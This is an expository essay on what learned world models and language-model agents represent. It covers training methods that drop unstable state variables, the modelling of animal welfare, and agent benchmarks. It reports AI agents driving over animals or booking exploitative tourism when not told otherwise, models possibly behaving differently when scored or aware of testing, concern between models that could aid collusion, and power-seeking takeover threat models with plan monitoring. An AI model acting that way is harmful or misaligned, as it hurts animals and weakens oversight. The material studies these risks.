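Without control, the first coordinate shrinks and the second grows. Suppose the encoder keeps only the first, scaled to a standard deviation of 1, so that $z_t = x_{1,t}/\sigma$. The next latent state is then $0.85\,z_t + 0.6\,a_t/\sigma$. The predictor can compute this exactly, so the prediction error is zero. If $x_1$ has a Gaussian distribution, $z$ has the distribution that SIGReg targets. But a disturbance of 0.01 in $x_2$ grows to about 8 after 30 steps without correction, and it does not affect the latent state.

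Mootz and colleagues' two-coordinate system, described earlier, also has a hidden variable that grows while the visible one stays steady. They assumed that the encoder omits the hidden variable. Toso and colleagues explain how ordinary training could produce that omission.

The proof shows only that this failure is possible. An encoder that kept $x_2$ could have an equally low loss, but the objective would not favor it.

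### Recovering the actions

Toso and colleagues' remedy is to add a network that predicts the actions in a short sequence from its first and last latent states. They call this endpoint inverse dynamics because it runs the dynamics backwards, from outcomes to actions. The loss is the average squared error over the $H$ actions in the sequence.

The example above shows why this helps. After two steps, the first coordinate is

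$$x_{1,t+2} = 0.7225\,x_{1,t} + 0.51\,a_t + 0.6\,a_{t+1}$$

A latent state that contains only $x_1$ provides one equation for two unknown actions, so the network cannot recover both. The second coordinate provides the other equation, $x_{2,t+2} = 1.5625\,x_{2,t} + 1.25\,a_t + a_{t+1}$, so the encoder has to keep $x_2$ for the network to recover both actions. With a single step, the encoder would not have to keep $x_2$, because the network could calculate the one action from $x_1$ alone.

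If the network recovers the actions exactly and the training data contain sufficiently varied actions, the encoder generally can't discard any direction that the actions can reach within $H$ steps. The latent state must have at least as many dimensions as there are numbers to recover. The effects of actions along unstable directions grow exponentially, so as $H$ grows they come to dominate the others, and these directions become the easiest to identify.

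The experiments used three simulated tasks. In the first, a cart had to balance a pole. The encoder received images together with the positions and speeds of the cart and pole, so the input contained the relevant information. Toso and colleagues tried three ways of choosing actions. A linear quadratic regulator approximated the learned model with a linear one near the upright position and derived a feedback rule from the linear model. A sampling planner tried 300 action sequences, refined the best ones and planned again after each step. A third planner improved its action sequence by following gradients through the learned model.

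| Training, pole-balancing task | Linear regulator | Sampling planner | Gradient planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step prediction with SIGReg | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| Multi-step prediction with SIGReg | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| One-step prediction with inverse dynamics | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The other two columns matter as much as the jump from 0% to 100%. The sampling planner could not have succeeded every time if the latent state had lost all information about the pole's tilt. Toso and colleagues accept that the models trained with SIGReg kept enough information for repeated replanning. Those models did not accurately capture small movements near the balance point. The result therefore supports the remedy more directly than it supports the claim that real training discards unstable modes completely.

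The second task, in which a two-legged robot had to walk, gives stronger evidence. Using a sampling planner with each model, the robot covered an average of 14.43 metres with the true simulator, 9.15 with a model trained by inverse dynamics, and 0.06 and 0.66 with the two SIGReg models. The third task, moving a point through a maze, had no unstable modes. The sampling planner succeeded in at least 90% of trials with inverse dynamics and in 90% with multi-step prediction and SIGReg, so inverse dynamics did no harm but wasn't needed. Each figure comes from ten trials, so small differences mean little.

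The method is designed to preserve what a controller needs to steer its own body, so it gives the model little reason to record that the vase broke. When the robot drives from the hall to the kitchen, its positions before and after already reveal which way it moved, and recording the break would not make its actions easier to recover. Inverse dynamics also gives the model no reason to keep information about things the robot can't influence, such as a child about to run into the corridor, although the prediction loss may.

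### What each family counts as relevant

The training methods differ in what it takes for the broken vase to improve a model's score:

| Training | What the score measures | When representing the breakage improves the score |
|---|---|---|
| Bisimulation | Whether merged states have matching rewards and transitions | When breakage changes a reward or a later movement |
| MuZero | Reward, value and action probabilities | When breakage changes the reward sooner or later |
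| Dreamer | The camera image and the reward | When breakage changes enough pixels, or the reward |
| Joint embedding | Predictable latent states that don't collapse | When breakage is easier to predict than whatever else could fill the same space |
| Joint embedding with inverse dynamics | The same, and recovery of the robot's actions | When breakage also helps to identify those actions |

Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, places such methods on a spectrum from faithful reconstruction to preserving only what affects value. Kim argues that a latent state is better if it keeps what its purpose requires and drops what interferes, not if it simply contains more information. For example, reconstruction helps when a task needs geometry but wastes capacity when the details don't affect action.

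That is good engineering advice when the purpose is known. But following it means treating anything outside the stated purpose as interference, and that may include the vase, even if it matters to a resident who didn't help state the purpose.

### Sufficient for the task, sufficient for safety

Wang and colleagues distinguish task sufficiency from safety sufficiency. Task sufficiency amounts to the control sufficiency defined earlier, which concerns only reward. One way to make safety sufficiency precise is to name a harm and require that the latent state predict it as well as the history $h_t$ does, for every sequence of actions:

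$$\Pr(\text{harm} \mid z_t, a_{t:t+H-1}) = \Pr(\text{harm} \mid h_t, a_{t:t+H-1})$$

The position-only model is sufficient for delivery but not for breakage, because a history with an image of a vase in the corridor implies a 50% risk, while one with an image of a cardboard box implies none. A model that is sufficient for safety may also be insufficient for the task. For example, a latent state that tracked only the robot's movements near the vase could predict breakage perfectly but be useless for finding the kitchen.

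A robot's good delivery record is no evidence that its model can foresee breakages, because the robot would have earned the same reward without that ability.

The equation also refers to one harm at a time. A latent state that predicts breakage may not predict scratches or noise that wakes a neighbour. Kim points out that a latent state would be sufficient for any reward or harm defined on the environment's true states if it were an exact belief state, meaning the full probability distribution over those states given the history, and the laws of the environment were known. No practical system has such a latent state, even for a flat.

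Engineers can narrow the gap for a named harm by adding prediction of that harm to the training objective. SPOWL, the system described earlier with a separate network for safety cost, does this. Errors in predicted cost then affect the encoder, so the model is also trained to predict the breakage. In terms of value equivalence, the designer has added a function to $\mathcal{V}$. This works only for the harms included in the objective, and only if the training data contain some breakages.

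### Would training without a reward solve the problem?

Many engineers would see this as a reason to leave reward out of training. A model that learns to predict large collections of video and robot recordings isn't tied to delivery times. Vases fall over in some of those recordings, and a model that predicts the falls well must represent something like fragility. The resident and the delivery firm could then use the same model with different objectives, as defenders of the neutrality claim propose. Zhu describes the "world" in "world model" as an ambition to learn what is useful across many environments and tasks.

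The theory partly supports this reply. The more functions a model must get right, the fewer distinctions it can safely discard, so a model trained for many purposes will probably keep more than a model trained for one. Broad training also removes the dependence on a single reward. But the joint-embedding models that Toso and colleagues analysed were also trained without a reward, and a model could still do equally well on their training objective without representing whether a pole was falling.

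The loss used to train an image encoder can affect control even when that loss involves only images. Toso and colleagues also tried two pretrained image encoders, DINOv2 and iBOT, which they left fixed while training the rest of the model. Neither encoder's training involved a pole or a reward. The linear regulator balanced the pole in every trial with iBOT and inverse dynamics, but never with DINOv2 under any training method they tried. Near the upright position, DINOv2's outputs changed by 22 to 26 times as much as the physical state, while iBOT's changed by about as much as the state. Toso and colleagues attribute this to the way DINOv2's training pushes apart images that differ only slightly, although they didn't test that explanation separately. They conclude that inverse dynamics can't recover information that a fixed encoder has discarded.

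The size of the latent state also limits what a model can keep, and this can matter even when the compression is slight. In a linear version of the pole-balancing task, the physical state had four variables and the latent state had three. The encoder trained with SIGReg had to discard only one direction, but it represented the unstable direction so badly that the controller failed. Larger latent states make such losses less likely but require more computation for each prediction.

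The sensor limit described earlier also remains. When Toso and colleagues removed the direct measurements of position and speed from models that used iBOT, success rates fell from as high as 100% to zero with every planner. The images and short history the models received did not reliably show how fast the pole was moving.

The limits that come from data are the hardest of these to see. In Toso and colleagues' two-coordinate example, the starting states varied thirty times as much along the stable direction as along the unstable one. They regard this as realistic, because a controller that avoids disasters rarely visits the states that reveal them. The same problem occurs in abstractions that weight each state by how often the agent visits it. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* describes an endless chain of states in which the whole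 task can shrink to a single state if the agent always moves right.

Large amounts of video don't necessarily help. Kim notes that a model trained only on observed sequences can learn which events go together without learning what would happen if someone acted differently. People in home videos usually step around a vase, so it survives. A model could learn from thousands of such clips that vases survive when someone walks down the corridor, and then predict the same for a robot that doesn't step around them. Recordings of robots knocking things over would correct the mistake, but someone would have to decide to collect them.

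These choices will matter less if models trained in different ways arrive at the same categories. A later section covers the evidence that they do. If they don't, justifying a general-purpose model takes the same kind of judgement as justifying a hand-written one. For example, developers have to decide whether to pay for recordings from cluttered flats as well as tidy offices.

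## Which beings a world model treats as having welfare

Breaking the vase is bad for the resident but not for the vase. If a cat also lives in the flat, the robot can do something that is bad for the cat itself. A welfare subject is a being for whom things can go better or worse. A model trained on recordings from cluttered flats could learn how cats move without having any variable for their welfare.

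### Four ways to represent a cat

Suppose the robot closes the bedroom door as it leaves, to save heat, and shuts the cat in for ten hours without water or a litter tray. The final state in the robot's world model depends on how the model represents the cat.

| How the model represents the cat | What it records after ten hours |
|---|---|
| Not at all | A closed door |
| As an obstacle | An undamaged object in the bedroom |
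| As an agent | An animal that will probably run out when the door opens |
| As a welfare subject | An animal in distress for most of ten hours |

A robot that models the cat as an obstacle has a reason to avoid driving into it, but the model records no damage from the closed door. Relative reachability, the side-effect penalty described earlier, is zero here if it ignores the number of steps, because the robot can reopen the door and so every arrangement of objects in the flat stays reachable.

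An agent model predicts what the cat will do. That can make matters worse, because a planner that expects the cat to run under its wheels has a reason to keep the door shut. Such a model may still contain information about distress, since a frightened cat moves differently from a calm one. The planner would use that information only to predict movement, but a designer could use it to penalize plans that distress the cat.

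A welfare model has a separate variable for how the cat is doing and predicts how each action would change it. The planner can then compare ten hours behind the door with ten hours in the flat. A being may need more than one kind of representation. To avoid hitting the cat, the robot also has to treat it as an obstacle. An unconscious person in the road has a great deal at stake but does almost nothing that a car needs to predict.

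### Choices inside a welfare model

A designer who adds a welfare variable for the cat still has to decide whether to add one for the goldfish, the spider behind the wardrobe and the robot vacuum cleaner. One option is to include the animals that welfare law protects. According to Vet Times' *‘Put animals back into welfare law’, new report warns Defra* (2026), the Animal Law Foundation has criticised Britain's welfare legislation for excluding many invertebrates and wild animals that people don't control. A model based on that legislation would cover the resident's cat but not a wild mouse under the floorboards.

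The designer also needs indicators, because no sensor measures distress directly. If the variable is the volume of meowing that the robot's microphone picks up, the planner can lower it by closing a second door, even if the cat is still distressed. If the variable is hours without water, the model records no distress in a cat that has water but is terrified of the robot. The Welfare Footprint Institute's *AI assisted tools* include separate programs for mapping an animal's feelings, tracking them over time and scaling them between species. The institute tells users to treat the results as drafts, not as validated estimates.

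Uncertainty about sentience, the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, raises another problem. Let $p$ be the probability that a shut-in animal is sentient. Suppose that, if it is, each hour of confinement costs it 2, in the same units as the robot's steps. Going back to let it out takes 6 steps. The expected loss from leaving the door shut for ten hours is

$$L = p \times 2 \times 10 = 20p$$

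so the robot should go back if $p$ is above 0.3.

| Probability of sentience | Expected loss if the door stays shut | Cost of going back | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | Leave it shut |
| 0.1 | 2 | 6 | Leave it shut |
| 0.4 | 8 | 6 | Go back |
| 0.95 | 19 | 6 | Go back |

For a cat, $p$ is so close to 1 that the uncertainty hardly matters. For a crab that has escaped from its tank, people could reasonably disagree about whether $p$ is above or below 0.3. Research on crabs can change $p$, but it can't settle how many of the robot's steps an hour of a crab's distress is worth. If it is worth 1 step instead of 2, the threshold rises from 0.3 to 0.6.

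Rounding $p$ before planning also changes the result. Suppose the model stores only the more likely answer, sentient or not. It then classes an animal with $p = 0.4$ as not sentient, the same as a cushion, and the robot leaves the animal shut in, although the expected loss from doing so is 8 and the loss from going back is 6.

A world model may also need to account for beings that don't exist yet. If the cat isn't neutered and the robot leaves a window open, there may be kittens in a couple of months. A model that lists only the animals present when planning starts has no variable for the kittens, so it predicts the same welfare whatever happens to them. A model that includes possible kittens needs a rule for valuing them. If it adds up the welfare of everyone who would exist, each contented kitten raises the score, so the planner favors plans that breed cats. Many philosophers reject that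 result and hold that failing to create a happy being wrongs nobody. But a planner that ignores possible beings also ignores kittens that would be born ill and suffer. A planner that looks only a few hours ahead avoids the question, but it also misses any distress that starts later.

### Animals and driving systems

Carmakers had a practical reason to represent animals long before anyone tested AI systems for concern about animals. Crashes involving animals kill around 200 people a year in the United States, and drivers in Sweden hit a moose about 20 times a day. The World Economic Forum's *Kangaroos are confusing self-driving cars* (2017) gives these collisions as Volvo's reason for building a system to detect large animals. This reason doesn't apply to cats, which are too small to endanger the people in the car.

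When Volvo tested the system in Australia, kangaroos confused it. Matthews (2017) reports that it used the ground as a reference point and could not work out how far away a hopping kangaroo was. Some simplified geometry shows why hopping might matter. Suppose a camera at height $H$ judges an animal's distance by assuming that its feet are on the ground. If the animal is at distance $d$ with its feet at height $j$, the estimate is

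$$\hat{d} = d\,\frac{H}{H - j}$$

With the camera 1.4 metres above the ground, a kangaroo 50 metres away and 0.7 metres off the ground would seem to be 100 metres away, then 50 metres closer when it landed. Volvo had run its tests in Sweden with moose, which stay fairly level as they move, so the tests did not reveal this weakness, according to The Drive.

The reported fault was in estimating position, so giving kangaroos more moral weight wouldn't have corrected it. Better distance estimates would have protected them even in a system with no concept of welfare.

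In October 2025, a Waymo driverless car killed KitKat, a well-known liquor-store cat in San Francisco's Mission District. In a statement quoted by Mission Local (2025), Waymo said that its car had stopped to pick up passengers and that the cat "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away". KQED reported that a city supervisor responded by calling for legislation to let voters decide whether robotaxis could operate locally.

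Video of the death came out in December. *Waymo Autonomous Vehicles Involved in Animal Deaths and Safety Concerns* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, states that the system failed to detect the cat under the vehicle. That may be true, but the death alone doesn't establish it. The sensors may not have covered the space under the car, or the system may have detected the cat and then lost track of it, as Cruise's car did with the woman it had hit. The system may also have predicted that the cat would run clear, or predicted the danger and given it too little weight. To choose between these explanations, an investigator would need a record of classifications and predicted paths like the one the NTSB published after the Tempe crash. An investigator would need the same kind of record for the small dog that another Waymo car killed in May 2023 (Guzman, 2023, *A Waymo driverless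 car hit and killed a ‘small dog’*).

### Species bias in language models

Language models are easier to examine because researchers can ask them questions and compare the answers. The earliest work examined word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers learned from text, so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. In *Speciesist bias in AI*, Hagendorff, Bossert and colleagues (2022) used embeddings trained on Google News, Wikipedia and Twitter to measure how close the words for humans, farmed animals and other animals were to positive adjectives. They found a bias by species and argued that language models reproduce it from their training text. This method detects associations between words, but it doesn't show how a planner would treat animals.

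Later studies tested whole answers. AnimalHarmBench (Kaņepājs et al., 2025) tests a model with questions about many categories of animal harm, and another language model grades the answers. *Speciesism in Natural Language Processing Research* (2024) tested Delphi, a system that gives moral verdicts, and several of OpenAI's GPT models, and none rejected speciesist practices. Adding an instruction against speciesism to the prompt only partly helped, though GPT-4 then gave more non-speciesist answers than speciesist ones.

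Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) found in *Speciesism in AI* that the models they tested reliably recognised speciesist statements but often failed to condemn them, especially when the statements concerned farmed animals. On a standard questionnaire, though, the models expressed weaker speciesist attitudes than people did. In dilemmas about whom to save, the models tended to be indifferent between a human and an animal with the same mental capacities. When the capacities differed, they often favoured the individual with greater capacities.

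### Agents that pay, or don't, to spare an animal

A language model that condemns cruelty in an answer might still drive over a pig to save fuel. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a farming game in which a language model controls two tractors that bring in corn across a pasture with nine farm animals and nine wild ones. When something blocks a tractor, the tractor stops and the model receives a short text naming the obstacle and listing the options. Driving over an animal or a hay bale uses no extra fuel, going round it usually uses 2 units, and hitting a rock uses 10.

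Nine models each played 30 shifts after being told they would be scored on crops delivered, teamwork and "morality", which the briefing didn't define. Eight of them also produced usable results under a neutral briefing that left out the morality criterion. The table shows the share of encounters in which each of five of these models drove on.

| Model | Animals, moral briefing | Hay bales, moral briefing | Animals, neutral briefing |
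|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 70% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 1% | 84.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 95% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 99% | 98.8% |

Every model avoided at least 99% of the rocks, so all of them could use the controls. They were also told which animal was ahead, so an omission from the description can't explain the deaths. When Brazilek and colleagues told Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 that the treatment of animals would count towards the score, both drove over fewer than 1% of the animals. The higher penalty changed their choices, so the earlier deaths happened because the models gave animals too little weight, rather than because they lacked a category for them.

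Haiku's written reasoning used two of the four representations, depending on the briefing. Under the moral briefing, it described a pig as "a living creature" and sparing it as worth 2 units of fuel. At the same point in the game under the neutral briefing, the description was "just an obstacle that gets flattened for free". Written reasoning isn't a reliable guide to what happens inside a model, but here it matched Haiku's choices. How a planner built on a language model represents an animal can therefore depend on the wording of its instructions.

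Small changes in wording affected how many animals the models drove over. Adding four points about how the tractor works to the moral briefing raised the share from about 3% to 18% for Sonnet 5 and from 4% to 39% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. None of the four points mentioned animals, and an irrelevant passage of the same length had no such effect. Reasoning also affected the results. With it switched off, Haiku drove over 94.3% of the animals despite the moral briefing.

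A low kill rate doesn't always indicate concern for animals. Sol spared hay bales as consistently as pigs, and its stated reason was to avoid damaging the bales. Terra spared nearly all the animals but flattened most of the bales, which is better evidence that it treated animals differently from objects. Even so, a model that spares animals because it expects to be scored on morality may not spare them when it isn't being scored. Some models also noted in their reasoning that they were playing a game.

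All nine models killed wild animals more often than farm animals, by between 0.6 and 24.5 percentage points. If each model were equally likely to differ in either direction, all nine would differ in the same direction only about 4 times in 1,000. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that the models partly valued farm animals as property, although the models' messages during play don't confirm this. Jotautaitė and colleagues had found the opposite in conversation, where models were more ready to justify harming farmed animals than wild ones. The two studies grouped the animals differently, but together they suggest that one questionnaire can't show how a model will rank species in every setting.

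*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tests a less obvious kind of harm. A user asks an AI travel agent for, say, an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, and the agent searches a list of six to eight options and buys tickets. At least one option exploits animals, and the researchers worded that option to match the request best. They expanded 13 scenarios to 52 by varying price, rating and order, then ran each of ten models through all 52 three times.

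Choosing at random would avoid the exploitative options 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided them 64.7% of the time, and the other nine models did significantly worse, with GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 at 19%. Comparing the models with random choice may make them look worse than they are, because a competent human travel agent would also tend to pick the option closest to the request, and nobody has yet tested human agents. A second version of the instructions is more informative. It described a travel company that cares about people, animals and places, without saying what to book, and the models avoided exploitation 17 to 77 percentage points more often.

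The results varied widely within a single type of exploitation. Agents avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time, but avoided a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time. If the agents' world models had a variable for the welfare of captive sea animals, these figures should have been closer, unless the alternatives on offer explain the gap. Across the 13 scenarios, agents were more likely to avoid activities whose public coverage focused on welfare problems, with a rank correlation of 0.58. The sample is small, but the pattern suggests that the agents recognised particular controversies more than they predicted how the animals would fare.

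Of the four models that took both tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best at avoiding exploitative bookings and the worst at sparing animals on the farm. The farm test gave each model information about the animal and the price of sparing it, while nothing in the travel test drew attention to the harm. A planner needs to both notice a harm and choose to pay to prevent it, which are different abilities.

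### Who should count

Some people would limit welfare variables to humans, because the planner's principals are people, who are responsible for what it does and can argue with one another about its objective. Animals could still benefit indirectly. For example, the robot would let the cat out because the resident would be upset to find it shut in. But if the resident didn't mind, the planner would give no weight to the cat's ten hours of confinement, however bad they were.

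Others think sentience is what matters. Peter Singer argued in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that similar suffering deserves similar consideration whatever the species of the sufferer. His principle rules out ignoring the cat because of its species, but it doesn't settle whether to consider the crab, which may not be able to suffer. The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness (2024) states that there is strong scientific support for attributing conscious experience to mammals and birds, and a realistic possibility of it in all other vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects. It also states that ignoring this possibility in decisions that affect an animal is irresponsible.

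Precaution could also extend to AI systems. Pope Leo XIV rejects this in a May 2026 encyclical, writing that machines do not feel joy or pain. Anthropic leaves the question open in its constitution for its Claude models, writing that it wants neither to "overstate the likelihood of Claude’s moral patienthood nor dismiss it out of hand" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Moral patienthood means having interests that count morally.

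Some models already behave as if other models had welfare. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, placed five models in seven settings where they directed, studied or worked alongside other AI agents. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the most apparent concern. It was the most likely to support an agent that expressed distress and, when designing experiments on other models, to give them a way to leave. It showed more concern for larger models, members of its own model family and agents that expressed more distress. Using these traits as indicators of welfare is doubtful, since a language model can write about distress whether or not it feels any. Cassel and colleagues measured behaviour and can't determine what caused it. They also warn that such concern could make misaligned agents more likely to cooperate.

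The main practical objection to a wide scope is that it would make planning impossible. Suppose 1,000 ants are crossing the garden path, each has a 2% chance of being sentient, and crushing a sentient ant counts as a loss of 1. The expected loss from driving over them all is $1{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 1 = 20$, the same as the loss from leaving a cat, which is certainly sentient, in the bedroom. Nobody can reliably tell a 2% chance from a 0.2% chance, so a guess about ants could determine most of what the robot does outdoors. The same reasoning would then extend to mites and bacteria, which are far more numerous.

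A planner only needs to consider beings whose welfare differs between its options. If two paths would affect ants equally, the planner can leave the ants out when choosing between the paths. Including ants in the world model doesn't settle how much weight their welfare gets, because that weight is set in the objective, where people can still disagree about it.

Concern for animals can also interfere with a task less than people expect. Terra drove over only 3 animals in 712 encounters on the farm and still harvested more crops than any other model. The researchers had given the tractors ample fuel, however, and with less of it, sparing animals might have conflicted more with harvesting.

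These replies don't remove the difficulty with ants. Any cut-off for ignoring small probabilities of sentience is somewhat arbitrary, but without one, huge numbers of doubtful cases can outweigh everything else. A designer could limit precaution in doubtful cases to measures that take little effort, such as choosing the emptier of two equally short paths. The objection is much weaker for cats and pigs, where the probability of sentience is high and the robot only has to look round the bedroom before shutting the door.

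### Developer documents and the EU code

Fortune describes Anthropic's statement about Claude's possible welfare as unusual for a technology company and contrasts it with the positions of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules. A model can therefore consider an animal that no rule mentions, but the outcome then depends on its judgement in each situation. In the farm scenario, Sonnet 5's judgement shifted with four lines about driving a tractor.

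The European Union's voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI has a safety and security chapter that applies only to the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would cover about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Making delivery robots or driverless cars doesn't by itself bring a firm under the chapter.

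An appendix to the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) includes non-human welfare in a long list of examples that developers will draw on when they identify possible risks from their models. A developer therefore has to consider non-human welfare at the start of its assessment, but may conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind. Non-human welfare isn't among the four systemic risks that every signatory must address, which are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues overstate the code when they write that it lists risk to non-human welfare as a systemic risk.

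The code's rules on reporting serious incidents are narrower still. A developer has 10 days to report a model's involvement in a person's death, and 15 days to report its involvement in serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment. Animal deaths have no category of their own, so a developer would have to report one as damage to property or to the environment.

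## Language-model planners that describe the world in words

The models in the farm test could distinguish a pig from a hay bale without a programmer defining either category, because they had learned the words from text. They were working as language-model agents, which repeatedly call a language model to choose actions, such as searching a database or steering a tractor, and pass the results back to it. Many of these agents also store their description of the situation in sentences, which serve the same purpose as the list of quantities in an aircraft controller or the vector of numbers in Dreamer.

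### From a tool's reply to an action

Suppose a language-model agent directs the delivery robot and can call a tool that returns the resident's forty lines of notes on the flat. One line mentions a vase in the hall, and a much later one mentions that the floorboard under it is loose. If the robot takes the short route, the board tips and the vase breaks half the time, though the vase would be safe if the board were firm.

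To save space, the agent replaces the notes with the model's summary of them. Each sentence in the summary is true: "The hall is passable. A vase stands on the left. The kitchen is at the far end."

The model then predicts where each route would lead. In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025), an agent's language model receives the current state, a candidate action and the agent's current understanding of the rules. It writes some reasoning, then describes the next state and the reward in ordinary sentences. For the robot's short route, it might predict that the parcel reaches the kitchen in 4 steps and the vase stays where it is. For the long route, it predicts 6 steps. With the earlier penalty of 20 for a broken vase, the agent scores the routes at $-4$ and $-6$ and takes the short one, although the true values are $-14$ and $-6$.

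As before, even a large penalty has no effect when the predicted risk is zero, but this omission is much easier to repair than one in a map that shows only free and blocked floor. The model already has the words "loose" and "board", so one more sentence in the summary could change the prediction.

*Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) writes the text that the model receives as $c(s_t)$ and the prediction as

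$$\hat{o}_{t+1} \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid c(s_t), a_t)$$

If two flats produce the same text, the model draws its predictions for both from the same distribution, although the wording may vary between runs. According to the paper, a real environment may be too large to describe faithfully in one prompt. A fixed text can therefore leave out evidence needed for a prediction while including a lot of irrelevant detail.

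The loose board can drop out at any point in the loop:

| Step | How the agent can lose the loose board |
|---|---|
| The tool returns data | The notes have no entry for the condition of the floor |
| The model summarises the data | The summary keeps the vase and drops the board |
| The agent retrieves old notes | Its search ranks the board below more recent entries |
| The model predicts outcomes | The text mentions the board, but the prediction covers only the parcel |
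| The agent chooses | The prediction includes the breakage, but the choice doesn't depend on it |

The last of these can happen because, as *WMLLM* (2026) observes, most systems use a language model's predictions to aid planning or evaluation, not to directly constrain the choice of action.

Long tasks add to the risk because an agent may rewrite its summary many times. If each rewrite independently has a 95% chance of keeping the board, the chance that the board is still in the summary after twenty rewrites is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%.

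### What ordinary language supplies

A designer who uses PDDL has to declare a property such as "fragile" before the planner can use it, whereas a language-model agent can use a property described in a sentence. Earlier systems often had a language model choose from a fixed set of labels for one environment, such as the preconditions and effects of cooking actions. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Word to World* that free text allows more general combinations.

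Many ordinary words also carry information about causes. "Loose", "fragile" and "leaning" describe how a thing is now and suggest what could happen to it next. Other words describe facts that a camera couldn't record. Calling a vase an "heirloom" implies a family history and a reason why money wouldn't replace it. "Borrowed" and "stolen" can describe the same movement of a key, so a model that records only positions can't distinguish borrowing from theft.

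A text state is also readable. The resident could read the agent's summary and add that the board is loose, which nobody could do with a vector of numbers. But reading helps less with omissions than with errors, because nothing in the summary would remind the resident that the board is loose.

### The argument that language agents are safer

In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) describe a language agent as having a language model at its core and files of sentences that work as its beliefs, desires and plans. They argue that these features make people less likely to lose control of a very capable AI.

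One argument for language agents starts with the difficulty of writing a reward. Researchers once tried to train a system to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones by rewarding it for the height of the red brick's underside. The system learned to flip the red brick over instead. A language agent could be instructed to "put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos", and its language model would distinguish stacking a brick from flipping it.

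They also expect a language agent's goals to carry over better to new situations. In one experiment, a system rewarded for opening chests learned to collect keys for their own sake, and kept collecting them when it had more keys than chests. In another, a system trained to find a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, and tended to choose the gem. Its training had never separated colour from shape. A person can tell a language agent that keys are only for opening chests, or that shape matters and colour doesn't.

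People can read a language agent's plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that the neural network inside the agent is still hard to interpret, but they note that human neurons are too, and we still explain people's actions by their beliefs and desires. They think readable plans would make it much easier to detect and stop an agent that was trying to gain power.

To illustrate the size of the effect, they begin with an estimate by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. It multiplies the probabilities that safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones (0.4), that some systems will then seek power (0.65), that this will permanently disempower humanity (0.4) and that the result will be an existential catastrophe (0.95). The product is about 10%. If language agents divide the first and third probabilities by ten and halve the second, the product falls to about 0.05%. If they instead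 halve the first and third and cut the second by a quarter, it falls to 1.9%. These reductions are the two philosophers' judgements, not measurements, and they depend on how widely developers will use language agents.

The point about Lego bricks is persuasive, because current models rarely misread an instruction that plain. Writing goals in words avoids some misreadings, but people still leave things out. In the farm and travel tests, models that understood their instructions often chose options that harmed animals when nobody had told them not to.

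Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini considered the worry that the language model might secretly pursue its own goals. They replied that it has no reason to mislead, because nobody tells it that its outputs control an agent. In many agents, however, the model is told this. The models in the farm test, for example, were told that they were directing tractors.

Their suggestion that a weaker, more trusted model should check each plan is more useful. That model could catch a plan to gain power, but not the risk to the vase if it read the same summary as the planner. Wang and colleagues warn that the parts of a system that predict and evaluate can fail together when they rely on the same representations and data.

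Another critic, Yum, objects that an agent that reliably follows instructions is also easier for malicious people to use. Kirk-Giannini answers that the original claim was about losing control of a system, which is a different danger from misuse.

### What words leave out

The pole-balancing problem shows why quantities are hard to describe in words. In the two-coordinate example from the section on training, an uncorrected disturbance of 0.01 grew to about 8 in 30 steps. "The pole is upright" is an equally good description with or without that disturbance. An agent can write down numbers, but rounding to two decimal places hides a disturbance of up to 0.005, which would grow to about 4 in the same time. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect language agents to struggle with tasks that need know-how, and suggest giving them separately trained modules for those tasks. Such a module would have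 its own state, which people might not be able to read.

Descriptions in words lose spatial detail for a similar reason. "A vase stands on the left" is true whether the vase is 10 centimetres from the robot's path or 60. In a text-based household game that Li and colleagues used, the text can leave out objects and spatial details that affect what happens next, such as the contents of a closed drawer.

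Agents that operate computers lose part of what is on the screen. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes a model that predicts what a phone, browser or desktop will show after a tap or click. The model represents screens as text outlines of buttons, fields and labels, not as pixels. If a photograph in an online shop shows a crack in a vase and the seller hasn't described it, the outline won't include the crack. Many language models also accept images and could detect the crack, but if the agent then stores a written summary of the image, the summary may omit it.

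Some patterns have no name, such as the sound by which a mechanic may recognise a failing wheel. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a language agent mining the seabed, cut off from human overseers, that meets an intelligent life form nobody has seen before. They think it could call the creatures a "new lifeform" and reason about them under that description. They accept that it might keep mining and harm the creatures, but a human might do the same, and the agent's reasoning would probably still be readable.

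They are right that words can be combined to describe something new, but the agent has to pick the thing out first. That is fairly easy for an animal in front of a camera. It would be much harder if the mining caused a slow chemical change that showed up only as a faint correlation among a dozen sensors, because no single reading would give the agent anything to describe.

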